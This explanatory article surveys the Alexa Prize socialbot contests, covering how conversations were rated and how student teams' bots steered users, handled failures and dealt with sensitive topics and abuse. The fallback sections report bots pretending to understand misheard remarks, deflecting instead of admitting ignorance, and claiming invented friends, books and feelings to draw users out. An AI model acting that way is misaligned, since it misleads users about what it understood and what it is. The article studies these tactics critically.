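# What social chatbot competitions before large language models revealed about rewarding conversations by user ratings

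## The contests and how conversations were scored

The Alexa Prize was a university competition in conversational AI that Amazon announced in September 2016 and ran on Alexa, the voice assistant in its Echo speakers. Its original contest, the Socialbot Grand Challenge, took place five times between 2017 and 2023. Student teams built socialbots, chatbots for open-ended social conversation rather than tasks such as setting a timer, and Amazon made them available to its customers in the United States. After each conversation, Alexa asked the customer to rate it from 1 to 5 stars. The teams saw these ratings every day and rebuilt their bots in response. The ratings also decided most of the places in the finals.

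The contests are an early, well-documented case of people, and sometimes algorithms, working for months to raise the score that ordinary users give to a conversation. Developers of large language models now do something similar when they train on human ratings. The documentation exists partly because Amazon insisted on it. Its *SocialBot Grand Challenge Rules* for the last contest required every team to submit a technical article detailed enough for others to replicate the work.

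### The goal

In the first contest, AWS (2016), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, promised $500,000 to the best team and another $1 million to its university if the bot could converse "coherently and engagingly with humans for 20 minutes". By the second contest, the goal also included a score of at least 4 out of 5 from the people talking to the bot, according to *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2018).

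Amazon was loose about whose ratings counted. The overview in its 2022–23 rules refers to a "user rating" of at least 4.0, but the clause governing payment required a composite score of 4.0 in the finals, where the scores came mainly from recruited judges. It also required at least two-thirds of the finals conversations to last 20 minutes. No team ever met both conditions for payment.

*Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) explains that Amazon deliberately avoided the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human. Users knew they were talking to a machine, and the goal was for them to have the best conversation possible.

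### What users heard, and what Alexa asked them

When a customer said "Alexa, let's chat", Alexa played a short message about the competition, and Amazon's system connected the customer to one of the competing bots at random. The bot introduced itself only as an Alexa Prize socialbot. The customer could stop at any time, and Alexa then asked for a spoken rating and offered the chance to leave a comment. Ram and colleagues say customers weren't told which university had built the bot so that their ratings would be unbiased. They had planned to accept only whole numbers, but added fractions because many users gave ratings like "three and a half".

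The random assignment was not always even. In the early weeks of the 2017 contest, Amazon sent more customers to the bots with higher average ratings, so those teams also got more conversations to learn from. For the semifinals, it gave every bot equal traffic. The closing message also changed between phases, from a request to help the university teams improve to a request to help choose the finalists. People may be kinder to a student project than to a finished product, though Ram and colleagues do not test this.

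The rating question was "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" Ram and colleagues quote it for 2017 and Khatri and colleagues for 2018. The same words appear in the organisers' reports on the next two contests, *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize*, by Gabriel, Liu and colleagues, and *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Fourth Alexa Prize*, by Hu, Liu and colleagues. Some of Amazon's summaries leave out "again". In *Announcing the 2018 Alexa Prize Finalists*, for instance, customers rate how they felt about speaking with the bot. This looks like careless paraphrase, since the technical report for the same year includes the full question.

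A more substantial change came in 2023, when the rules based the rating on "the user's satisfaction with the conversation" and the opening phrase became "Alexa, open Alexa Prize". Being satisfied with a chat is different from being willing to have another one, since a user may enjoy ten minutes of film trivia and feel no need to repeat it. Alexa did not ask users under either wording whether the bot had understood them or whether what it said was true.

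Many users did not rate their conversations. *Advancing Open Domain Dialog*, a paper by the organisers (Johnston, Flagg and colleagues, 2023), reports that among conversations longer than 30 seconds, rating buttons on devices with screens raised the share that were rated from 45% to 55%.

### Two ways of choosing a winner

In each contest, the bots with the highest average star ratings from users in the semifinals went straight to the finals, two in 2017, 2018 and 2023, and three in 2020 and 2021. Amazon then used broader criteria to add wildcard finalists, one in each of the early contests and two or three in each later one. In 2017, more than a thousand Amazon employees talked to the bots and rated how coherent and engaging they were, and senior scientists reviewed the teams' papers. For 2020, Amazon's *Five Alexa Prize finalists announced* (2020) lists as criteria the depth and breadth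 of the topics a bot covered, the appropriateness and accuracy of its responses, and the scientific merit of the team's paper.

In the finals, judges scored the conversations instead of users. Khatri and colleagues report that in 2018 one person talked to the bot while three judges listened and decided independently when the conversation had stopped being coherent and engaging. Once a majority wanted it to end, the clock stopped and each judge gave a score from 1 to 5. These scores determined the prizes, though the 2022–23 rules allowed Amazon to include the users' semifinal average with no more weight than a single judge's score.

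The winners' figures in the table come from Amazon's announcements for 2017 and 2018, Emory NLP's *Alexa Prize Winner 2020* (2020) for the third contest, and Amazon's *Advancing the field of conversational AI with the Alexa Prize* for the fourth. Emory's announcement doesn't include a duration, and Amazon's announcement of the 2023 result includes neither a score nor a duration.

| Contest | Winner | Average score in the finals | Average duration in the finals |
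|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sounding Board, University of Washington | 3.17 | 10 min 22 s |
| 2018 | Gunrock, University of California, Davis | 3.1 | 9 min 59 s |
| 2019–20 | Emora, Emory University | 3.81 | not announced |
| 2021 | Alquist, Czech Technical University | 3.28 | 14 min 14 s |
| 2023 | GauchoChat, University of California, Santa Barbara | not announced | not announced |

Scores from the finals are easy to confuse with the public's ratings. Emory University's *Emory team makes finals in Amazon’s Alexa Prize for artificial intelligence* (2021), for example, calls the 3.81 a user rating, although it came from the finals. The finals durations are also easy to misread, because one person's job was to keep talking and judges decided when to stop. Ordinary users mostly left early, and the median public conversation in 2018 lasted 2 minutes 18 seconds.

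Conversations could get longer without scoring higher. According to VentureBeat's *Amazon taps its socialbot challenge to boost conversational AI*, conversations in the 2021 finals averaged 12 minutes 42 seconds across the bots, more than double the 2020 figure, and three finalists reached 20 minutes, which had happened only once in the earlier contests. Yet the best score fell from 3.81 to 3.28. The two panels may have marked differently, so the comparison is only rough.

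Two of the five winners were wildcards. Amazon's *Alexa, tell me more* names the bots from Prague and Edinburgh as the users' choices in 2018, but Gunrock, the wildcard, won. *Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge Year IV* (Hakkani-Tür, 2021) lists Emory, Stanford and the University of California, Santa Cruz as the users' top three in 2021. Alquist entered the final as a wildcard and won. The teams kept changing their bots between the semifinals and the finals, so users and judges scored slightly different systems, but both winners would have missed the final if user ratings alone had decided who advanced.

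### Inside a socialbot

Nearly all the teams built the same kind of machine. Suppose a user says "what do you think about the Mars mission".

1. **Speech recognition.** Amazon's software turned the sound into text and passed it to the team's bot with a confidence score. The teams never received the audio.
2. **Language understanding.** The bot worked out what the user was doing (asking for an opinion), what the sentence named (the Mars mission) and what the topic was (space travel). Many bots also estimated the user's mood.
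3. **Reply generation.** Several separate modules each proposed a reply. One might hold a script about space, another might look up a news story, another might search a store of old conversations for something similar, and a neural network might write a new sentence.
4. **Ranking.** A response ranker scored the candidates and chose one. A dialogue manager kept track of the conversation and decided when to move to a new topic.
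5. **Speech.** Amazon's software read the chosen text aloud in Alexa's voice.

The chatbots relied mainly on machine learning at the start and end of this chain, and less in the middle. Amazon had trained the speech recogniser on large amounts of conversational data. For language understanding, some teams wrote rules to detect what a user wanted, and others trained classifiers on Reddit comments or on examples from paid crowd workers. Ram and colleagues report that most of the 2017 teams used templates and rules to produce replies, in some cases with software descended from ELIZA, the 1960s program that answered people by rearranging their own words. Most also retrieved ready-made replies from collections of dialogue, and a few used neural networks to generate replies to the public.

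Bots shifted slowly from hand-written rules toward neural models. Gabriel and colleagues found that many bots still used hand-written rules to manage the dialogue in 2019–20. That year Amazon offered the teams a neural generator built on GPT and then GPT-2, early language models from OpenAI. Two teams, Athena and DREAM, reported no benefit from neural generation, while Gunrock and Stanford's Chirpy Cardinal combined it with their scripted material throughout. Teams also differed in how they chose replies. Hu and colleagues describe how, in 2021, DREAM used rules and Athena used a neural ranker trained on Alexa Prize data.

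Where teams used machine learning, they mostly trained it on something other than the star ratings. A ranker trained on Reddit, for example, learned to prefer the comment that had actually followed another comment, which was not necessarily the reply a user would enjoy. There were exceptions from the start. In 2017, Heriot-Watt's Alana and the University of Montreal's MILABot both trained rankers on user ratings. But ratings influenced the bots mainly through the students, who read the ratings and comments, compared themselves with an anonymous leaderboard, and rewrote their scripts. From 2018, Amazon's toolkit also let them run A/B tests, giving different users different versions of a bot and comparing the scores.

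Ram and colleagues concluded from the first year that work on the user's experience of the conversation took the least effort and brought the largest gains. They also reported that the teams that put most of their effort into science were not among the users' favourites.

### Terms for working towards a score

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of what a designer wants. The contest used star ratings and how long conversations lasted as proxies for good conversation.

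A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its next reply. A student can write it as a set of instructions, or an algorithm can learn it by trial and error (reinforcement learning).

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which turns of a conversation led to its single final score. In 2017, a typical conversation with one of the finalists lasted 11 turns. If the user rated it "two", the cause might have been the third reply, the last one, or a misheard word.

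A *reward model* learns to predict human scores, and its predictions are then used to train another system. In 2017, Amazon's team trained a model on 60,000 rated conversations to predict their star ratings, but it intended the model for evaluation and did not use it to train the bots.

*Human-feedback training*, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), teaches a language model to produce answers that get high scores from people or from a reward model fitted to people's judgments. It automates the process of repeatedly adjusting a system in response to ratings, which the socialbot teams mostly did by hand.

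### Large language models and the end of the contest

Large language models became central in the fifth contest, in 2023, when all nine teams built them into their bots. Smaller ones had been used since 2019, generally as a fallback when the bot had no suitable reply prepared. Johnston and colleagues write that competitive teams in the early contests had relied on hand-crafted conversation flows for common topics. In 2023, for the first time, some bots performed well with little or no hand-written conversation, including the winner. *GauchoChat* (2023), the winning team's own report, describes a language model as the main source of replies, with a second, trained component choosing the model's instructions. Language models of the time answered well but seldom led the conversation, and a social bot has to suggest something when the user runs out of things to say.

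The best seven-day average rating that any bot held at the end of the last public phase was 3.71 stars in 2020 and 3.56 in 2021, and *Advancing open domain dialog* reports 3.50 for 2023. The rating question had changed by then, and the public's expectations of chatbots may have changed too, so the lower figures do not show that the bots got worse. Average star ratings are therefore a poor measure of progress from one year to the next.

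The fifth contest appears to have been the last. Amazon's rules page still describes it as the current one, and the company has since moved its university competition to a different subject. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes the replacement, in which five teams that built safe AI assistants for software development competed in head-to-head tournaments against five teams that built bots to attack them. Amazon's *Call for Proposals* (2025) scheduled a second round, on software agents, to run from December 2025 to October 2026.

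## Team reports: steering users towards prepared topics

Users could bring up any subject, and no student team could prepare for all of them. Many teams therefore steered users towards topics for which the bot already had material. Their technical reports explain how they did this and what they hoped to gain.

### How Sounding Board worked

The most detailed account is Hao Fang's doctoral thesis, *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2019), about Sounding Board, the 2017 winner. Fang led the student team that built the bot.

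The bot depended on a store of short texts, which the team's software updated every day. Most came from Reddit. The store held about 30,000 surprising facts, 24,000 amusing thoughts, 23,000 trivia questions and 452 jokes, along with headlines, practical tips and information about films. The team wanted snippets that made sense without much context. It first tried a Reddit forum where people debate their opinions, but the posts were too serious and political for casual chat, so it switched to one for idle, funny observations. A filter removed posts containing profanity, sex or violence.

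The software then linked each text to the nouns it contained. If a headline and a fact mentioned the same person, the bot could use that person to get from one to the other. A typical stretch of conversation went like this:

1. The bot greeted the user and offered a short menu of topics.
2. It acknowledged the user's answer, often by repeating the topic it had recognised.
3. It presented a fact, joke, thought or headline about that topic.
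4. It checked the user's reaction, and sometimes asked whether to continue.
5. It offered something else on the same topic or moved to a linked one.

The students wrote the rules for these steps by hand and let users interrupt at any point. If a user asked about a subject the bot had nothing on, it looked for a related one. For example, if asked about Google Scholar, it might offer to talk about Google. If that failed, it suggested something else, such as a popular topic. The bot also used a personality quiz to choose topics that might suit the user.

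### Who was leading the conversation?

Fang illustrates the method with a sample conversation assembled from parts of real ones. The table shows who set the direction at each point.

| Turns | What happens | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks to chat. | User |
| 2–4 | The bot asks about the user's day, then suggests robots, science or sports. | Bot |
| 5 | The user ignores the menu and names Superman. | User |
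| 6–9 | The bot makes a joke about Clark Kent's glasses and tells a story about the actor Henry Cavill. The user reacts briefly to each. | Bot |
| 10–14 | The bot brings up a film called *Superman* and asks whether the user has seen it, which part was best and whether they like the director. | Bot |
| 15 | The user asks to talk about science. | User |
| 16–22 | The bot reads a headline about neural networks, gives advice on car accidents and tells a pun about a dog's car. | Bot |
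| 23 | The user asks how many stars there are. | User |
| 24 | The bot answers and asks whether to go on with science. | Bot |
| 25 | The user asks for celebrities instead. | User |
| 26–28 | The bot picks Beyoncé and asks a trivia question about her. | Bot |
| 29 | The user ends the conversation. | User |

The user has real control, since the bot accepts every change of subject, but the bot decides almost everything that follows. When the user asked for science, the bot gave one headline. Because that headline mentioned self-driving cars, the bot followed it with a tip about writing down number plates after an accident.

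In the Superman exchange, the bot describes the film as a 1997 comedy directed by Meccartin and Raffi. Those details fit an Indian film in Malayalam, but the user's favourite scene seems to be the one where Superman meets Lois Lane, so they are probably discussing different films. The conversation continues anyway, because the bot's next line doesn't depend on which scene the user liked.

Users rated only whole conversations, but Fang later trained a model on those ratings to estimate how well individual parts had gone. By its estimates, the best of seven ways to introduce a topic, on average, was to take one from the item the bot had just presented. The worst was to pick a noun out of the user's last remark when the user hadn't asked to change the subject. For instance, when one user said that a film had good music, the bot offered to say something interesting about music. These estimates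 suggest that the bot did better when it drew the next topic from its own material than when it tried to draw one from what the user said.

### Why narrow questions were easier to handle

Teams had a practical reason to ask questions with few possible answers. They worked from Amazon's transcripts of users' speech, which had no punctuation and often contained mistakes. In a sample of conversations with Stanford's bot Chirpy Cardinal, even a human annotator couldn't make sense of 22% of what users said, according to Stanford AI Lab's summary of its research.

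If a bot asks "What would you like to talk about?", the user might name anything, and the bot has to identify the topic from a transcript that may be wrong. If the bot offers robots, science or sports, it mainly has to tell three words apart, so when the transcript reads "signs", the user probably said "science". A yes-or-no question leaves even fewer likely answers.

Chirpy Cardinal's design puts numbers on this advantage. Paranjape, See and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, explain how the bot decided whether a phrase referred to a particular Wikipedia article:

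score = the article's monthly page views × the share of links to the article that use that phrase

The bot normally took up a subject only if the subject scored above 10,000, but the threshold for films dropped to 1,000 when the bot had just asked for the user's favourite film. Asking a narrower question let the bot act on weaker evidence.

Knowing the topic also helped correct errors in transcripts of users' speech. Gunrock, the 2018 winner, compared the sound of a user's words with a list of popular film titles (Yu, Cohn and colleagues, 2019, *Gunrock*). In the paper's example, a user's recommendation is transcribed as "stars born", and Gunrock replies about *A Star Is Born*.

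Even teams that disliked scripts offered users menus of topics. Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017) argued in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* that nobody could write enough rules for open conversation and that a bot should learn from data instead. Yet their bot, MILABOT, had a stock reply saying it would really like to talk about "news, politics or movies". The team also wrote 40 conversation starters by hand. Those about animals and films were associated with higher ratings than those about news, politics and travel, so the opening topic seems to have mattered even for a bot built around machine learning.

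### How other teams steered

**Gunrock** divided conversation into 11 modules, most for topics such as films, books and animals. Each module followed hand-written rules from one stage of a conversation to the next, mixing facts with opinions and questions. Yu and colleagues wanted separate modules so that the bot could track context and go deeper into a subject. They also wrote more than 1,000 answers to questions about the bot, to give it a consistent personality.

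Yu and colleagues criticised bots that relied on yes-or-no questions, which they thought made users passive. Their bot, Gunrock, would steer someone towards films but then ask what had been so exceptional about the one they chose. Users who gave longer answers also gave slightly higher ratings, though the team acknowledged that talkative people may enjoy chatbots more.

**Alquist**, from Prague, used dialogues written for particular topics. Fang presents these as one attempt to fix the shallow conversations that all the bots had. In a dialogue tree, the writer prepares a question, anticipates the main kinds of answer and writes a continuation for each. The conversation can stay on one subject for many turns, but only where someone has written the branches. When a user mentioned something its writers hadn't covered, Alquist could form an opinion by searching recent tweets about it and checking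 whether they were positive or negative.

**Emora**, the 2020 winner, focused more on the user's own life. Its designers thought bots spent too much time delivering information, whereas people spend much of ordinary conversation sharing experiences. Emora still relied on hand-written templates, so its prepared questions differed more in subject than in method. Questions about someone's day or family suit a bot with limited knowledge because the user supplies most of the content.

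**Chirpy Cardinal** used scripts for some subjects and GPT-2 for others. Its scripted film module asked the user to name a film, asked what they thought of it, offered a fact, and moved on to one of the actors and then to another film with the same actor. Paranjape and colleagues call the lack of user control its main weakness, but say they needed the content, especially early in the contest.

The bot opened conversations about everyday life with a hand-written question, such as what the user had eaten for breakfast, and GPT-2 wrote the replies that followed. GPT-2 produced 20 candidates at each turn, and the bot usually picked one that contained a question, to give the user something to answer. If fewer than a third of the candidates contained questions, the bot ended the discussion, because the team took this as a sign that the model had run out of good questions. The team kept these discussions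 short, at 2.75 bot turns on average, because the model tended to ask for information it already had or to confuse its own earlier remarks with the user's.

Safety was another reason to prepare material in advance. Chirpy Cardinal exchanged opinions with users. For this, its team collected 900,000 tweets in which people gave reasons for liking or disliking something, but approved only 1,012 of those reasons, on 109 topics such as animals, food and days of the week. Paranjape and colleagues wanted to avoid a repeat of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became notorious for offensive posts in 2016. They admit that their caution also ruled out sincere conversations about difficult subjects.

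### What users lost

Some users noticed that the bots were steering the conversation. Stanford AI Lab quotes complaints to Chirpy Cardinal such as "you ask too many questions", and some users of SlugBot, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, also found it too controlling.

Steering could also keep the conversation shallow. In the rated Sounding Board conversations that Fang analysed, users took about 22 turns and covered more than eight topics on average, or fewer than three turns per topic. The bot covered news especially thinly, reading out a headline and then changing the subject to a person or organisation mentioned in it.

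Users would have found it hard to tell how little Sounding Board had on a given subject. Its 30,000 facts were linked to about 186,000 topics, so it could respond to a wide range of requests, but it must have had little material on many of those topics. For example, users often asked about quantum physics, but the bot had only three items on it apart from headlines.

The teams defended this steering mainly by arguing that relying on neural models was worse. Fang wrote in 2019 that neural models trained on conversations still performed less well than hand-written ones, and suggested that they hadn't learned when to lead and when to listen. Stanford AI Lab later found errors in 53% of the replies that Chirpy Cardinal's neural model produced in a sample of conversations. These included repetition, invented information and questions the user had already answered.

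Among Chirpy Cardinal's general conversation modules, the more scripted ones also had a stronger positive association with ratings. Users who went along with the bot tended to rate it higher than users who gave commands or asked questions, and Fang found a similar pattern for Sounding Board. This doesn't show that people like being led. Paranjape and colleagues point out that users may take control because they are already unhappy with the conversation.

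MILABOT is a partial counterexample. Its best version, which used machine learning to choose among replies, averaged 3.15 stars, compared with 2.92 for all the teams in the 2017 semifinals. However, the finalists averaged 3.31, and MILABOT still used many templates. The argument for scripts was also specific to its time and no longer held for some of the 2023 bots.

### Stanford's attempt to give users more control

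Chirpy Cardinal's designers wanted users to lead more, but asking them to choose a subject didn't work very well. Many couldn't think of one, especially with Alexa waiting for an answer, a problem Paranjape and colleagues call "decision fatigue". Users brought up something new in 26% of turns after a question alone, and in 33% when the bot made a remark of its own before asking.

*Effective Social Chatbot Strategies for Increasing User Initiative* (Hardy, Paranjape and Manning, 2021) tested this more systematically in four experiments with live users. It defined initiative as how much the user changes the direction of the conversation. For example, a user who answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question shows no initiative, while one who asks the bot a question shows a high level.

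The researchers couldn't label every reply by hand, so they automatically measured its number of words, its number of noun phrases, and how unpredictable it was to a language model trained on users' earlier remarks. To check these measures, they labelled 245 exchanges themselves and found that all three tended to rise with initiative.

The first two experiments changed a single bot turn and produced 8,889 user replies. The third removed some or all of the questions from several parts of the bot and covered 157,363 turns. The fourth replaced some of the neural model's replies with back-channels, which are brief signals of attention such as "I see", and covered 23,783 turns.

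| What the researchers varied | Average words per user reply |
|---|---|
| Form of the bot's turn | Question: 3.55; statement and question: 3.74; statement: 4.36 |
| Type of statement | General: 4.15; personal experience: 4.25; personal opinion: 4.61 |
| Share of questions removed | None: 3.77; 33%: 3.75; 66%: 3.91; all: 4.01 |
| Share of replies replaced by back-channels | None: 4.11; 33%: 4.39; 66%: 4.20; all: 4.30 |

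Replacing a question with a statement made users' replies 23% longer, which was less than one extra word. Removing questions throughout the conversation had a smaller effect. Back-channels worked best in moderation, and using them a third of the time also raised the average conversation length from 24.0 to 25.8 turns. When the bot used only back-channels, some users responded with back-channels of their own or kept repeating themselves.

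Longer replies don't necessarily mean that users are leading, so three graduate students who didn't know about the strategies labelled how much initiative users showed in another 400 turns. These included about 50 replies to questions and about 50 to statements. Low-initiative replies, such as naming a favourite food when asked for one, fell from 31 after questions to 2 after statements. Medium- and high-initiative replies rose from 7 to 21, but replies with no initiative, which left the next move to the bot, also rose, from 8 to 22.

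Hardy and colleagues believed that sharing control would make conversations more satisfying, but they couldn't test this directly because the contest rules let them ask users only for the usual rating. That rating fell slightly as they removed more of the bot's questions. They suggest this happened because they had designed the bot to ask questions, and it responded poorly when users went in new directions. This is plausible, and they also considered individual star ratings noisy. Still, a team that chose between these versions by star rating would have kept the questions, even though some users were complaining about them.

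## Team reports: fallbacks, deflection and pretended understanding

Steering kept many conversations on subjects the bot could handle, but users still said things it couldn't interpret or answer. The teams prepared fallback responses for these moments. Some of these responses told the user plainly that the bot had failed, while others made the failure hard to notice.

### What a bot did when it was stuck

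The team reports describe similar remedies, which form a rough sequence. No single bot used all of them in exactly this order.

1. Try another transcript. Amazon's speech recogniser supplied several guesses at what the user had said. In Fang's sample conversation, the top guess has the user answering "How's your day?" with "I'm five". Sounding Board found "I'm fine" among the alternatives and replied that it was glad to hear it.
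2. Admit the problem. Sounding Board could say "Sorry, I couldn't understand what you said", which left the user to repeat or rephrase it. It could also read a question back as it had heard it, so that the user could catch a mistake.
3. Give a generic reply. Sounding Board had a store of all-purpose responses for questions that fitted none of its main categories.
4. Offer a fact, joke or story instead of an answer.
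5. Change the subject, if necessary by reading out a list of topics.

Alana, the bot from Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, relied heavily on the fourth step. In *An Ensemble Model with Ranking for Social Dialogue*, Papaioannou, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2017) describe its facts, jokes and stories as a "deflection strategy" for when it found no suitable response. If every component failed, Alana told the user a random fun fact, such as that Americans eat an estimated 18 acres of pizza a day.

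Alana's method of choosing between replies also made it less likely to admit ignorance. An early version used a hand-written formula that took points off replies resembling "I don't know" (a weight of −0.24) and gave points to questions (+0.2), because the team wanted users to keep talking. The formula rewarded relevance far more, with a weight of +3 for replies that named the same people or places as the user. But between two equally relevant replies, the one that admitted ignorance would usually score lower.

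Paranjape and colleagues at Stanford first had their bot fall back on an apology, "Sorry, I'm not sure how to answer that", but they thought it made users feel ignored and not understood. They added a fallback in which GPT-2 wrote possible replies, a filter removed any that asked questions or gave advice, and another part of the bot then changed the subject. In their example, the user asks what the bot finds interesting. GPT-2 produces a line about liking the violin, and the bot then offers to go back to talking about Neo, a character from *The Matrix* whom the user had mentioned earlier.

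Paranjape and colleagues say GPT-2's fallback replies could "show understanding of what the user said". The model had the user's words as input, so its replies could be relevant. However, the bot used them only when its other components had nothing to offer except a stock apology.

Honest replies could also sound foolish. In slides from a talk, Ostendorf (2018), the Sounding Board team's faculty lead, gives an example in which a user says "how about robots" and then "what's up with robots". The transcript had no punctuation, so the bot took both phrases as the name of one topic. It apologised for not being very familiar with "robots what's up with robots", although robots were on its menu.

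### Four practices that are easy to confuse

People sometimes call all of these replies evasive, but they leave the user knowing different things.

| Practice | Example | What the user can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting failure | Sounding Board says it couldn't understand | The bot has failed |
| Evading a question | Alana answers with an unrelated fun fact | The question went unanswered, but the reason is unclear |
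| Carrying on as if the bot had understood | Sounding Board calls a misheard remark "interesting" | Often nothing |
| Claiming human experiences or friends | Chirpy Cardinal says it has been missing its friends | The claim is invented, if the user stops to think about it |

A single turn can combine several of these tactics. When Sounding Board misheard one user, it replied, "You're asking: do you want off. I actually don't know", and then offered to tell them something else. The bot revealed what it had misheard and admitted ignorance before changing the subject. Chirpy Cardinal's line about the violin instead hid its lack of an answer by inventing a musical preference.

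### Carrying on as if the bot had understood

In Fang's example, from the conversation about Superman, the user described a favourite scene. The transcript had "Lewis Leah", probably for Lois Lane, and the alternative transcriptions were also wrong. The bot said "Interesting" and moved on to the film's directors. Fang writes that the bot "pushes the conversation forward as if it understood".

Sounding Board recovered the user's meaning in the "I'm five" exchange but not in the Lois Lane exchange. Both replies sound equally attentive, so the user can't tell whether the bot got their meaning right.

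Pretending to understand matters little when the topic is Lois Lane, but it can matter more in other exchanges. In another transcript from Ostendorf's slides, the user's turn is a garbled string of words ending in "sure stop". The bot answered "No problem. Let me think" and suggested a new topic. If the user was asking to stop, the bot agreed and then kept the conversation going.

The teams saw recovering smoothly as part of good conversation. One of Fang's design principles was that the bot should acknowledge the user properly and tell confused users what they could do next. People also nod along to remarks they haven't quite caught, especially in a noisy room. About a fifth of what users said to Chirpy Cardinal was unintelligible even to a human annotator, so asking users to repeat themselves each time would have interrupted the conversation every few turns.

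This defence is good for small talk, where the user loses little if the bot misses a detail, but weaker when the user has asked for something. A person who nods along can also work out later what the other speaker meant and return to it, whereas Sounding Board went on to its next prepared line about the film.

### Invented friends, walks and favourite actors

Sounding Board often presented material from its database as something it had picked up in daily life. It introduced facts with "My friend in the cloud told me that" and headlines with "I read this article recently". Before its joke about Clark Kent's glasses, it said the thought had occurred to it while it was high up in the cloud. These lines are partly jokes about being a computer program, and the bot had already introduced itself as one.

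Other bots made such claims without joking. In UC Davis' *Alexa, Let's Chat*, a reporter who had wanted to talk about artificial intelligence describes being asked by Gunrock to name a favourite actor. Gunrock said its own was Leonardo DiCaprio and praised his performances and environmental work.

When a user mentioned a book, Chirpy Cardinal could use a template to say that it had read the book last year and "couldn't put it down", whatever the title. It also claimed to love the food and beaches in Mexico.

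The Stanford team tested some of these claims in an experiment on how to ask users about their feelings. The bot used one of ten openings before the question. In a neutral one, the bot said only that it wanted to check in. The others mentioned positive or negative feelings, either the bot's own or other people's, and some added a story. In one, the bot said it had been missing its friends and finding it hard to focus. In another, it described a walk in the fresh air.

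Paranjape and colleagues measured the length of users' replies. The neutral opening drew the shortest replies, and negative feelings generally drew longer replies than positive feelings. Replies were longer still when the bot added a story to its own negative feelings. The researchers concluded that users are more willing to share feelings after the bot has shared some.

However, when the openings mentioned negative feelings, users wrote more if the bot attributed them to other people than to itself. The bot could therefore get longer answers without pretending to be sad. The later Stanford experiments on initiative (see the previous section) also give little reason to invent experiences, which drew barely longer replies than general statements and shorter replies than opinions.

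Reply length doesn't show whether users believed the stories or minded them. Fang reports that test users of Sounding Board's personality quiz liked hearing the bot's own answers and that these greatly improved the experience, but gives no figures. People can enjoy a chatbot's answer to a personality question without thinking the bot has a personality. The risk that they will think so is greater if they are lonely or very young, but neither report examines such users separately.

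### Medical advice, politics and other sensitive subjects

The teams were not permitted to answer some questions, including requests for medical, legal or financial advice. Paranjape and colleagues call these "red questions" and trained a classifier to recognise them, using posts from Reddit forums where people ask for such advice. When the classifier detected one, Chirpy Cardinal told the user that it couldn't answer.

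Sounding Board put "which stock should I buy" in the same category as sexual questions and always deflected both. This kept the bot from giving bad advice, but Chirpy Cardinal's refusal is more useful because a user who hears that the bot can't give medical advice knows to ask someone else. After a deflection, the user may think the bot misheard and try again.

The bots often read out political news but avoided arguing about it. Sounding Board took some of its headlines from Reddit's politics forum. Alana's team trained a neural model on Twitter and found its replies interesting but often offensive and political, so they switched to filtered small talk from Reddit.

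A bot that repeated the user's words to show it was listening could repeat profanity. Sounding Board replaced swear words in its own speech with harmless nouns chosen at random, which some test users found funny.

Chirpy Cardinal's handling of the coronavirus pandemic was more careful than most of these deflections. The bot never raised the subject. If a user did, it acknowledged how stressful the situation was and offered up to four news updates. It then asked about something pleasant, such as a nice thing that had happened to the user that month, and used GPT-2 to respond to the answer. After that, a script moved the conversation to films.

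This was still a planned change of subject, but the user first got information and some sympathy. Conversations that used this module more tended to get higher ratings. Here, what served users seems to have gone with higher ratings, though users who wanted to talk about the pandemic may have differed from other users.

### How chatbots responded to sexual harassment

Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser, who worked on Alana, used conversations from the contest to study the more difficult case of sexually explicit remarks from users. In *#MeToo* (2018), they estimated that about 4% of 360,000 conversations contained such remarks. The New Statesman reported that the severity of the abuse was unexpected.

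They condensed a sample of these remarks into 35 prompts, ranging from questions about the bot's gender to sexual insults and demands. They gave the prompts to commercial assistants, older rule-based chatbots, bots trained on conversations and, for comparison, chatbots built for sexual talk. Two annotators sorted the 689 replies by type.

The commercial assistants mostly failed to engage, for example by saying they didn't know or offering search results. Rule-based bots often deflected or gave no reply. Bots trained on conversations were frequently incoherent, but some of their replies sounded flirtatious. When a user said they loved watching pornography, one of them asked which shows the user preferred.

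Cercas Curry and Rieser had suspected that offensive training data caused such replies, so they trained a model on Reddit conversations with the profanity removed. It still produced replies that people could read as flirting. One likely reason is that these bots replied as if they had understood. A reply like "Please tell me more about that!" is safe after a remark about gardening but encourages someone who has just made a sexual comment.

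In their follow-up, *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019), Cercas Curry and Rieser expanded the set to 109 prompts and 2,441 replies. They recruited 472 crowd workers to judge the replies by the standard of acceptable behaviour at work, and converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

Polite refusal scored highest, at 0.480, followed by no answer at 0.445. Telling the user off scored 0.423 and deflection 0.414. Flirting (0.344) and insulting the user back (0.341) scored lowest. Individual scores varied much more than these averages, and many differences in the middle of the ranking were not statistically significant.

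The highest-rated reply also depended on the remark and the rater. Avoiding a direct answer ranked first after sexual demands but tenth after questions about gender and sexuality. Raters aged 45 and over gave jokes an average score of 0.308, while every younger group gave them more than 0.42. The age comparison used only 190 of the raters.

These raters were onlookers, and the replies they considered proper may not be the ones that stop a user from being abusive. Cercas Curry and Rieser acknowledged this and wanted to test the strategies with real users.

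### What stopped users from being offensive again

The Stanford team ran that kind of test on Chirpy Cardinal's users. When the bot detected a phrase from a list of offensive expressions, it gave one of several replies, and the researchers checked whether the user was offensive again in the same conversation. Paranjape and colleagues reported the first results in 2020.

| Bot's reply | Users who offended again |
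|---|---|
| Ask why they said it | 52.0% (±4.9) |
| Ask why, using their name | 63.8% (±7.0) |
| Decline to discuss it | 55.4% (±4.9) |
| Decline, using their name | 39.1% (±6.1) |
| Decline and change the subject | 58.3% (±4.7) |
| Decline, using their name, and change the subject | 34.6% (±6.6) |
| Confront them and change the subject | 56.7% (±4.2) |
| Show empathy and change the subject | 46.1% (±4.6) |

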